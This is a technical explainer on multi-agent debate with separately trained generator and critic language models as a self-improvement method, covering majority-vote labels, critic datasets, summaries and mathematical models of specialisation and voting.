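# Multi-agent debate with separately trained generator and critic models as a source of diverse answers for self-improvement

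## Self-training, debate and why differences between answers matter

Multi-agent debate with separately trained generator and critic models is a method for improving a language model using its own answers. It starts with several copies of one base model. Some copies, the generators, each write a first answer to a question. Others, the critics, read those answers and write revised ones. Each copy then trains on its own successful answers, and the cycle repeats. Training the copies separately is meant to keep their answers diverse. In the usual approach, one model trains repeatedly on its own output, and its answers may become so similar that it can learn little from them.

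### Sampling, chains of reasoning and finetuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To produce an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it yields one answer per question. Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling picks improbable tokens.

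Models do better on problems with several steps when they write out the steps before the answer. For example, if a parking lot has three cars in it and two more arrive, the model writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, instead of just "5". Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Two sampled chains can differ in wording, method or final answer, and a difference in one doesn't always mean a difference in the others.

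Unlike sampling, finetuning changes the model. It continues training on a smaller set of example texts, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make those examples more probable. When finetuning raises the probability of solutions resembling the examples, the total probability of all other outputs falls by the same amount, because probabilities sum to one.

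### Voting, and when it helps

The simplest way to use varied answers is to count them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct chains, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect chains lead to a range of answers. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school word problems rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled chains. The method requires no training, but it does need final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

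Majority voting can improve accuracy when solvers make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two options, and three solvers each pick the right one 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. Three identical solvers always give the same answer, so their majority is still right 60% of the time.

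Solvers can also differ without being independent. Every solver in the following table is still right on 60% of questions, and only the questions they get wrong change.

| Where the mistakes fall | Questions on which the solvers disagree | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three solvers identical | 0% | 60% |
| Mistakes independent | 72% | 64.8% |
| All three wrong on 10% of questions, exactly one wrong on the other 90% | 90% | 90% |
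| Exactly two wrong on 60% of questions, none wrong on the other 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the solvers disagree on most questions, and the vote is less accurate than any one of them. Showing that answers differ therefore doesn't show that voting over them helps. For a vote to help, the solvers have to make mistakes on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers to the same question.

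Individual accuracy matters too. On a question with two options, three independent solvers who are each right 40% of the time are right only 35.2% of the time when they vote. With more than two options, voting can help even when individual accuracy is below 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right on only 30% of its samples, and voting still recovers the correct answer if the wrong ones are spread thinly. If the wrong ones concentrate on a single tempting error, voting entrenches it. This is a practical concern for weak models on difficult material, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

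### Training a model on its own answers

Self-consistency needs dozens of samples per question to improve accuracy. A self-improvement loop is meant to build that improvement into the model's weights. It generates answers to a set of training questions, filters out those that look wrong, finetunes the model on the rest, and repeats the process with the finetuned model. Each cycle is a training iteration.

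*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of self-training, used known answers to filter the model's reasoning. It had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write a chain of thought for each question and kept the chains that ended in the correct answer. For each question the model got wrong, *STaR* supplied the right answer as a hint, collected a chain leading to it, and added that chain to the training set without the hint. Each iteration started again from the original model and finetuned it on the newest data. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 72.5% after this training.

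Zelikman and colleagues added hints because a model that trains only on questions it already solves gets no signal from the rest, and without hints the loop eventually stopped solving new ones. They also tried to fix this by sampling more answers at a higher temperature, but the resulting models were worse. The higher temperature produced more chains that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the filter kept them because it checked only the answer.

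STaR needs an answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggested in passing that a majority vote might replace it, and Huang, Gu and colleagues did this later in 2022 in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 reasoning chains from PaLM for each training question, found the most common final answer, and finetuned the model on every chain that reached it. One of their examples is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two chains reach $108, and the filter drops a third that leaves out the appetizer and gets $96.

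This filter cannot catch a wrong answer that most chains share. Huang and colleagues relied on the observation that, on GSM8K training questions, wrong winning answers usually had fewer votes and so contributed fewer chains to the training set. Their results with PaLM support this approach. Voting accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, and single-chain accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching voting accuracy before training. However, they reported only one pass of this procedure. They also found that the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, which they attributed to a narrower spread of outputs.

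Newer work builds on both methods or compares its results with theirs. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline. *Semantic Voting* (2025) connects the work of Huang and colleagues to later methods such as TTRL, which turns the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. It notes that these methods still depend on answers that can be matched exactly.

### Debate among copies of one model

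In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) let answers influence each other, unlike in a vote. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives the others' answers, with an instruction to use them as additional information and update its own. The agents can repeat this step. A debate round is one pass in which every agent answers once.

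In one example, two agents must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round of debate, one agent makes a mistake in the algebra and arrives at 225 by trial and error. The other calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gives the correct total of 595. After reading that solution, the first agent corrects its count of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 after one more round.

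Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of ChatGPT, with three agents and two debate rounds. On arithmetic expressions, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote among agents 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On GSM8K, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Each test had only a hundred problems, and the margins of error on GSM8K were close to four points either way, so debate's lead over voting on GSM8K could be chance. Its lead on arithmetic is much less likely to be. Du and colleagues also show debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote over the first answers cannot do.

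Some debates also converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. Du and colleagues describe the agents as rather agreeable, perhaps because of how developers train chat models. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions for longer led to slower agreement and better final answers. The agents in the 2023 experiments usually converged by themselves. The later trained version ends with a majority vote over the last debate round, which settles any remaining disagreement.

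Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had used "debate" differently, for a method of oversight in which two agents argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Debate takes a lot of compute because every agent answers several times and has to process the others' text. Du and colleagues acknowledged this but suggested that the answers from a debate could be used to train the base model. Debate would then be the stage of a self-improvement loop that generates and filters the training data.

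### Why the loops stop

Such loops tend to run out quickly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer a way to see why. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let f* stand for the same answers after the model has checked them and the filter has given more weight to those that passed. Their generation-verification gap is

gap(f) = J(f*) − J(f),

the improvement that the model's own checking brings. If finetuning reproduces the filtered answers faithfully, the gap is also roughly what one training iteration gains.

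The gap can vanish because the answers have become too similar for the filter to choose between them, or because the checking no longer separates good answers from bad ones, even though the answers still vary. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a handful of training iterations, at a rate that did not depend on model size. The effective diversity of the answers declined over the same iterations, which they treat as a possible cause. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports the second explanation, at least for small models. It reports that a 1-billion-parameter model frequently turned correct solutions into incorrect ones while revising them.

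Self-training does not always stall early. STaR ran for 16 training iterations on arithmetic and 36 on GSM8K, though it had an answer key to filter by. Recent systems without an answer key still stall. *R-Diverse* (2026) tracked R-Zero, a self-play method, on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. R-Zero's average on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third training iteration and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A variant that penalises repetition in the self-generated practice problems improved through all five iterations and reached 52.6. This variant diversifies the questions rather than the answers, so the result is only indirectly related to the claim about debate.

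*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the idea of separate copies. The experiment held data and computation fixed and varied how many models shared them. With GPT-2, a single model trained on its own output did best only when there were fewer than three training iterations. Over ten iterations, four models with separate shares of the data did best. The models were very small, were scored on how well they predicted text, and did not debate.

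In January 2025, *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposed training generators and critics separately. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, and its six authors include all five from the 2023 debate paper. It starts from the observation that successive steps of self-improvement can bring diminishing returns. Some earlier loops were short, such as the one in *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which ran for three training iterations. At about the same time as *Multiagent Finetuning*, *MALT* (Motwani, 2025) also trained role-specific models on their joint output, but it graded the final answers against known solutions. *Multiagent Finetuning* used the majority answer from the end of the debate as the label, so its loop needs no answer key.

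They claim that copies trained on separate data specialise and keep their chains of reasoning diverse, and that this lets the whole system keep improving for many more training iterations than a single model does. The claim that diversity causes the longer improvement most needs testing, because such a system also has trained critics and uses far more computation on each question, and either could produce gains without diversity.

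## How the generator and critic models are trained and used

The method needs a base model and a set of training questions, but no answers to them. Whoever runs it also chooses how many generators and critics to use (N of each), how many debate rounds to hold, and how many training iterations to run. Subramaniam and colleagues mostly used three generators and three critics, with two debate rounds. With those numbers, training goes like this:

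1. Copy the base model six times. Three copies become generators and three become critics. All six have the same weights at this point, so the names only mark what each copy will do.
2. Give a training question to each generator, which answers it without seeing any other answer. This is the first debate round.
3. For each critic, have a language model summarise the first answers of the other agents.
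4. Have each critic write a revised answer after reading its summary. This is the second debate round. In a longer debate, steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the critics read summaries of each other's revisions.
5. Extract the final answer from each revision in the last debate round and take the most common one. This is the majority answer, which serves as the label for the question.
6. After debating every training question, build six datasets, one for each copy, out of answers that match the majority answers.
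7. Finetune each copy on its own dataset.
8. Return to step 2 with the finetuned copies and start the next training iteration.

In the earlier debates of Du and colleagues, one agent wrote both a first answer and its revision. Here, generator 1 writes the first answer and critic 1 writes the revision, and the algorithm treats the two as a pair. In the first training iteration, the generator and the critic are still the same model, so the first set of labels comes from an ordinary debate among copies of the base model, while later labels come from trained agents.

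Single-agent finetuning, the main comparison method, trains one model on the successful answers from all the agents, then uses that model for every agent.

### Answering new questions

After training, a second, shorter algorithm answers new questions, using nothing from training except the six sets of weights. The finetuned generators answer the question, the finetuned critics revise the answers after reading summaries, and the system returns the majority answer from the last debate round.

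The final vote counts only the critics' last revisions. If all three generators are right but two critics then switch to the same wrong answer, the system's answer is wrong. Diversity among the generators can therefore improve the result only if the critics pick out the better answer from those they receive.

Subramaniam and colleagues also keep all the copies after training and have them debate every question, whereas Huang and colleagues trained one model to do nearly as well alone. The trained system therefore still uses several times the computation of a single answer.

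### What goes into each dataset

For a question x, let aₙ be the first answer from generator n, bₙ the last revision from critic n, and v the majority answer. Both aₙ and bₙ are full responses, including the reasoning, and "aₙ = v" means that the final answer in aₙ matches v.

Generator n trains on its own first answers that match the majority answer:

Gₙ = {(x, aₙ) : aₙ = v}

A generator never trains on another generator's text. If it gets a question wrong and the others get it right, the question adds nothing to its dataset, because this method has no equivalent of STaR's hints.

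Critics have two datasets each. One holds the cases in which the pair was wrong at first and the critic corrected it:

Cₙ⁻ = {(x, aₙ, …, bₙ) : aₙ ≠ v and bₙ = v}

The other holds the cases in which the pair was right throughout:

Cₙ⁺ = {(x, aₙ, …, bₙ) : aₙ = v and bₙ = v}

"Right" and "wrong" here mean only that an answer does or doesn't match the vote. The dots stand for any revisions in between, and with two debate rounds there are none. A critic's final training set is a mixture of both kinds:

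Cₙ = w·Cₙ⁻ + (1 − w)·Cₙ⁺

The plus sign means "combined with". The weight w, a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter sets, is the proportion of examples drawn from the corrected cases, in which the answer changed. In the remaining examples, the answer stayed the same. Subramaniam and colleagues mix the two so that critics learn to handle both correct and incorrect first answers. A critic trained with w = 1 could learn to change every answer.

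The weight also limits how much data a critic gets. Suppose that over 500 questions a pair produces 40 corrected cases and 300 that were right throughout. With w = 0.5, the largest training set without repeats has 80 examples, 40 of each kind, which leaves 260 unused. With w = 0.2, it has 200 examples, 40 corrected and 160 right throughout. As the generators improve, they make fewer mistakes for the critics to correct, so keeping w fixed means training on fewer examples or repeating some.

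### One question through the whole procedure

For example, three generators answer the question "A tray holds 3 rows of 5 pencils, and someone takes 3 pencils away. How many are left?" The first multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15, subtracts 3 and answers 12. The second removes one pencil from each row, which leaves 3 rows of 4, and also answers 12. The third omits the subtraction and answers 15. All three critics then answer 12, so the majority answer is 12.

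| Pair | First answer | Revision | Added to the generator's dataset | Added to the critic's datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Its solution by subtraction | Right throughout (C₁⁺) |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Its solution by shorter rows | Right throughout (C₂⁺) |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | Nothing | Wrong at first and corrected (C₃⁻) |

The first two generators train on different methods for the same question, which is supposed to preserve diversity. In single-agent finetuning, one model would train on successful answers from every agent.

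It is less clear what the third critic learns from its example. Its summary is made from the answers of the other agents, which both answered 12. If it is given only that summary, it never receives the 15 that it supposedly corrects, and it only has to repeat their answer. The first critic has the harder task, because its summary contains both 12 and 15 and it has to choose between them. Yet its example counts as "right throughout", because the algorithm sorts examples by the pair's own first answer.

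The paper's descriptions of what a critic receives differ. In its general account of debate, each agent builds on its own previous answer and a summary of the others. The training algorithm gives the critic only the summary, while another passage has critics evaluate the outputs of all the generators. The definition of the critic datasets includes the pair's earlier answers but doesn't mention the summary. These versions would train somewhat different skills. A critic given its own side's earlier answer can learn when to abandon it, whereas one given only the others' answers can learn to choose among them or combine them.

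*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a later system, keeps the division into generators and critics but avoids the ambiguity by giving each critic the question and the full text of all answers from the previous debate round.

They also changed what counts as success for a critic. In the original method, an example in which the critic merely agrees with three correct generators can carry as much weight as one in which it rescues the group. Pulici and colleagues score a critic relative to the generators it reads. Leaving aside a smaller term for brevity, the score is

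2 × (critic's correctness − average correctness of the generators),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the pencil example, two of three generators are right, so a critic that answers 12 scores 2 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.67. It would score 2 if every generator had been wrong and 0 if every generator had been right. Unlike the original method, this one needs known answers to calculate the score.

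### When the majority answer is wrong

Now take the question "A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The correct answer is $100, because 20% of $100 is $20. A tempting mistake is to add 20% of $80, which gives $96. Suppose the first two generators make this mistake, the third answers $100, and all three critics settle on $96.

The label for this question is now $96. The first two generators train on solutions that add 20% to the discounted price. The third generator's solution is correct, but it is excluded from training because it doesn't match the label. The first two critics each get a training example whose answers count as "right throughout". The third critic gets one in which changing a right answer to a wrong one counts as a successful correction.

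In the next training iteration, the first two generators are more likely to repeat the mistake on this question and on similar ones. The third generator trains only on its own text, so its training data contains no direct example of the mistake. Separate training keeps this error out of one generator, whereas single-agent finetuning would teach it to the one model that plays every agent. However, all three critics, which cast the votes, do learn the error.

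Debate can also produce a correct label when most of the first answers are wrong. A vote over the first answers would have chosen $96, which had two of the three votes. If two critics had found the third generator's reasoning convincing, the majority answer after debate would have been $100. The third generator would then have gained a correct example, and the first two would have gained none.

Sometimes no answer has a real majority. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, ran debates among three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Before training, the three agents failed to agree on 45.6% of questions, and all three agreed on only 13.4%. When all three answers differ, the tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as the most common. A weak base model can therefore fill its own training set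 with nearly random labels.

#### Chance and bias

A majority vote can give a wrong label by chance when there are few samples, or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error mathematically in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Drawing more samples reduces the error due to chance, but cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

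The difference matters for a method with three votes per question. Adding agents would help on questions where the model favors the right answer and hurt on those where it favors a wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%, going from three independent votes to 63 cuts the share of wrong labels from about 35% to about 5%. If it instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the same change raises that share from about 65% to about 95%. These figures are only illustrative, because votes after a debate aren't independent.

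In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, even with 64 sampled answers per question. They describe a feedback loop in which training on a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

The remedy was to have a model translate solutions into short Python programs, run the programs, and give extra votes to solutions that the results confirmed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. On MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Outside evidence seems to help most on problems where the vote is least reliable.

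#### How much damage wrong labels do

Training on majority answers can work almost as well as training on known answers. Samanta and colleagues compared the two using reinforcement learning on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which all the agents shared. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, debates among the trained agents scored 48.6% with known answers and 44.8% with majority answers. On GSM8K, they scored 83.2% with known answers and 84.2% with majority answers. The researchers warn that the method needs a reasonably competent base model and may amplify its existing biases.

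*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. In reinforcement learning, a training step combines the effects of many questions, and each question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that same question. Unrelated errors therefore mostly cancel out. If one label is wrong because of a subtraction error and another because of a misread date, the two don't push the model in the same direction. Errors that share a cause add up, and larger batches don't remove them.

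The discount question is an example of a shared cause, because a model that adds 20% to the discounted price will probably do so on every question of that type. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also predicts problems when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. Subramaniam and colleagues used a fixed set of only 500 questions, so each iteration repeats questions that the model may have already learned to get wrong. Their method finetunes on selected text instead of using reinforcement learning, so the cancellation result may not apply exactly.

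Even when a label is wrong, the filter still removes wrong answers that differ from it. For example, if the label is incorrectly $96 and a generator incorrectly answers $64, the filter discards the answer, as it should. *TRUER* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where such an answer gets no reward. Wrong labels do harm mainly by causing the filter to keep wrong answers that match them and discard correct ones.

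Critics trained on the same labels as the generators can also learn the generators' mistakes. *TRUER* describes methods that train a verifier, a model that judges solutions, on majority answers, and warns that the verifier can inherit the majority's mistakes. In the method of Subramaniam and colleagues, the generators and critics also learn from the same vote. If the generators share a misconception that wins the vote, the critics learn to accept it and then help decide the next labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first but later make it collapse, as the model learns to produce answers that agree with each other whether or not they are right.

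### Where the differences between copies come from

The copies start with the same weights and work on the same 500 questions. Each generator learns to make its own successful answers more probable, and nothing in the training objective rewards the copies for being different. The generators begin to differ only because sampling gives each one different answers, which become different training examples.

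Subramaniam and colleagues describe training each model on "independent sets of data", by which they mean these separate outputs. The datasets aren't statistically independent, because a shared vote decides what enters all of them. The vote also reduces the diversity of final answers, because every surviving example for a question has the same final answer and training therefore pushes the copies towards agreement. The copies can still differ in wording and method, and they may give different answers to questions they haven't trained on.

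Random sampling alone makes the generators differ only slightly at first. Suppose the base model has two equally likely methods for every question. Over 500 questions, a generator will use the first method about 250 times, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 11. The share of each method therefore varies between generators by only about two percentage points, although two generators will often use different methods on the same question. For one generator to specialise in the first method, these small differences would have to grow over later training iterations, as each generator trains on answers from its own slightly altered model.

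Generators differ more systematically from critics than from one another, because generators learn to answer questions while critics learn to revise earlier answers. Even if the three generators remained nearly identical, training could still make the critics better at revising. A gain from the full system therefore doesn't by itself show that the generators have specialised.

Other approaches make copies differ more directly. Pulici and colleagues divided their training data into three non-overlapping sets of 7,500 problems and gave each agent different questions. Yilun Du, who developed the original method with Subramaniam and colleagues, suggested in an interview with the software company Arize that later versions could start from different base models. These would differ in knowledge and habits from the start, so the method would not have to rely on chance to produce those differences.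 Du also suggested prompting a single model to reason in varied ways.

### What summaries remove

Du and colleagues usually gave each agent the full text of the others' answers. With five or more agents, this text became too long for the model, so they had ChatGPT summarize it first. Debates with summaries were also more accurate than debates with the full text. This may be partly because, as they observed, agents in long debates struggled to process all of the input and tended to focus on the most recent answers.

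In the version with trained critics, summaries are meant to cut repetition and keep the most important details. For example, three solutions to the pencil question might all restate the problem and calculate 3 × 5 = 15, but differ on whether to subtract 3. A summary can include the shared steps once, followed by the disagreement.

A summary can also leave out information the critic needs. In the discount example, it might include one agent's answer of $96 and another's of $100, but omit the check that 20% off $100 leaves $80. The critic would then have two conflicting answers without the evidence to choose between them. A summary that included only the more popular answer would omit the correct one.

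*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves a result about the most extreme case, a filter that keeps only what the agents agree on. Let Y be the correct answer, X what the reader already knows, T the agents' full messages, and F(T) what remains after filtering. Then

I(Y; F(T) | X) ≤ I(Y; T | X),

where I measures how much the messages reveal about the correct answer beyond what X already reveals. Filtering can't add information about Y, because everything in F(T) comes from T. An ideal reader with the filtered text therefore can't make fewer errors on average than one with the full text, and will make more if the deleted disagreements contained useful evidence.

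A good summary keeps disagreements, so it loses less than this filter does. Real critics also aren't ideal readers, and a language model may miss a decisive step in three long solutions but notice it in a short summary, even though the summary contains less information. The theorem is therefore compatible with the better results of Du and colleagues.

Summaries also limit which differences between responses reach the critics. If two generators use the same method but word it differently, the summary probably removes that difference. It is more likely to keep differences in final answers, and it keeps differences in method if it describes the reasoning. Diversity measurements that count varied wording among generators may therefore include differences that don't reach the critics.

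Most debate systems do not summarise messages. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 10.6% do, mainly to limit input length and communication overhead. Pulici and colleagues left summaries out because they would have needed another model and because the answers of a few agents fitted into the input. They suggest that summaries might be worthwhile with more agents.

### Training settings

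Subramaniam and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models (Phi-3, Mistral and Llama-3) and on GPT-3.5, which customers can finetune through OpenAI's online service. For the open models, they used full finetuning, which can change every weight in each copy. The main settings for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Setting | Generators | Critics |
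|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3 | 3 |
| Debate rounds in which they answer | First | Second |
| Passes through the dataset (epochs) | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate, first training iteration | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, later training iterations | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the first training iteration, the critics train at a tenth of the generators' learning rate and go through their data once instead of twice, so they probably stay much closer to the base model. In later iterations, generators and critics use the same rate.

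The training set was 500 randomly chosen questions, with another 500 for testing. That is a small set for full finetuning of a model with billions of weights. A generator that matches the majority answer on 60% of the questions has only 300 examples to learn from. The low learning rates and few epochs limit how closely the model can memorise them.

Pulici and colleagues replaced full finetuning with LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen base model. Their six agents share one copy of the base model and differ only in their adapters. The agents therefore need much less storage, but this setup also limits how different training can make them.

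### Agents that merge their solutions

Subramaniam and colleagues also tested a cooperative variant, in which each agent in the later debate round tries to merge the other agents' solutions into a better one instead of criticising them. For the pencil question, an agent might combine the multiplication from one solution with the subtraction from another. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the majority answer is still the label.

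This variant was tested with GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, GSM8K and MATH, using three agents and two debate rounds. Finetuning improved accuracy by a few percentage points compared with the same cooperating agents without finetuning, so training on a group's successful answers seems to help even when the agents aren't looking for each other's mistakes. Some of these gains may be partly due to chance, since with 500 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single result is about 2.2 points. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of diverse generators from that of better merging.

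## Mathematical models of specialisation, voting and critique

At the start of training, only chance makes the copies differ. Subramaniam and colleagues include a small mathematical model of how these differences could grow until each copy specialises. The model doesn't cover how a group of specialists arrives at one right answer, which later work on debate and voting addresses.

### Why small leads grow

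In the model of Subramaniam and colleagues, every question belongs to one of three topics, A, B or C. A copy's skill on a topic is the share of that topic's questions it answers correctly, and every copy starts with a skill of 0.33 on each. In each training iteration, a copy trains on the questions it got right, so it practises most on its best topic. Its skill on topic A changes from S_A to

S_A × (1 + S_A / (S_A + S_B + S_C)),

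and its skills on B and C change in the same way. The three skills are then divided by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This step stands for the copy's limited capacity.

Suppose one copy happens to have skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on three topics. The update changes the first to 0.40 × 1.40 = 0.56 and each of the others to 0.30 × 1.30 = 0.39. Dividing by the new total, 1.34, gives about 0.418, 0.291 and 0.291. The copy is now a little better at its best topic and a little worse at the other two.

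The same thing happens in every later iteration. Dividing by the total cancels the average growth, which was a factor of 1.34 in this example. The best topic always grows by more than the average, so the copy's skill on it keeps rising. Three exactly equal skills would stay equal, but with a finite number of questions a copy will do slightly better on one topic by luck.

Small leads grow slowly at first. The table follows a copy's skill on its best topic when the other two are equal.

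| Starting skill | After 1 iteration | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.40 | 0.418 | 0.56 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |

Subramaniam and colleagues ran five training iterations in their main test of repeated training. If one step of the formula matched one real iteration, a copy that began with a skill of 0.34 would have barely specialised after those five iterations. But a step of the formula has no known equivalent in real training, so the table illustrates the pattern of specialisation and doesn't predict how long it takes.

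### What specialisation alone can't do

Subramaniam and colleagues offer the model as a simple illustration. The points in this subsection, which they do not make, come from working through the model's equations and limit how far the model supports the method.

The first limit is that no copy gets better overall. Each copy's three skills always add up to 1, so if the topics are equally common, its accuracy stays at one third, whether its skills are 1, 0 and 0 or 0.33 on each topic. The model can therefore explain why copies become different, but not why the system becomes more accurate.

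Each copy also drifts towards whichever topic it happened to lead in, regardless of what the others are doing. Three copies can settle on three topics in 27 equally likely ways, and only 6 of these (about 22%) cover all three topics. With five copies, the chance of covering all three rises to about 62%.

Voting doesn't benefit even when the copies together cover every topic. If each of the three copies has mastered a different topic, only one answers any given question correctly. That copy loses the vote whenever the other two give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the vote is a three-way tie, and a random pick is right a third of the time. The next table assumes that wrong answers never match, which is the more favourable case.

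| Topics the three copies settle on | Chance | Questions with at least one right answer | Accuracy of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different topics | 2 in 9 | 100% | 33% |
| Two copies on one topic, one on another | 6 in 9 | 67% | 44% |
| All on the same topic | 1 in 9 | 33% | 33% |

The vote is most accurate when two copies specialise in the same topic and no copy covers the remaining one. When the copies cover every topic, at least one always gives a right answer, but the vote selects it only a third of the time. To use the copies' specialised knowledge, the system needs a way to recognise a right answer other than counting how many copies gave it.

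Random specialisation also doesn't necessarily raise the chance that at least one copy is right. That chance is 70% when averaged over the table's rows. It is the same for three unspecialised copies that are each right on a third of questions and make independent mistakes, since 1 − (2/3)³ = 70%. However, copies of one base model usually share many mistakes, so their chance is below 70% without specialisation. Specialisation can raise it by making their mistakes less alike.

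Finally, the model assumes that copies train on correct answers, whereas the real method keeps answers that match the majority answer. If only one specialist answers correctly and the critics reject its answer, that specialist loses an example that would have strengthened its specialisation. Both the final answer and the training data therefore depend on whether debate can identify a correct answer that only one generator gave.

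### Debate as counting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't help agents recognise right answers. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is the probability that it would give that answer, which equals the answer's share of the total count. For each answer it reads, including its own, the agent adds one to that answer's count.

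For example, three agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After all three answer, each agent adds the three answers to its counts, which raises its total from 10 to 13.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
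| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. A particular debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but these effects cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

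The belief stays constant on average because wrong answers add to the counts just as right ones do. If agents are right 60% of the time, on average 60% of the answers they add are right, so their average belief doesn't change.

Voting after the debate doesn't change this conclusion. With the numbers above, a vote over the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with about 64.6% after one round of updating. The later vote is slightly worse because all three agents have read the same answers, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads all of them at once.

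#### When the result applies

The result requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another, the usual setup for debates among copies of one model. It also holds when each agent reads only its own earlier answers. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, because some then see more right answers than others.

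For agents that differ, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the group's pooled belief stays constant on average if all the agents read one another and have the same total count.

Separately trained generators and critics don't fit the main condition, because a critic may be more or less accurate than the generators it reads. If the critic only counts answers, its expected belief in the correct answer moves towards the generators' accuracy, so it gains nothing from being more accurate than they are. For example, if the generators are right 60% of the time, reading three of their answers lowers the expected belief of a critic with counts of 7 and 3 from 70% to (7 + 1.8)/13, or about 68%. A critic that starts at 50% rises to about 52%.

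Choi and colleagues also leave debates with a summariser for future work, but Subramaniam and colleagues use summaries. This model relies on counts of each answer, and a summary that lists each distinct answer only once would remove those counts.

#### How well the result fits real debates

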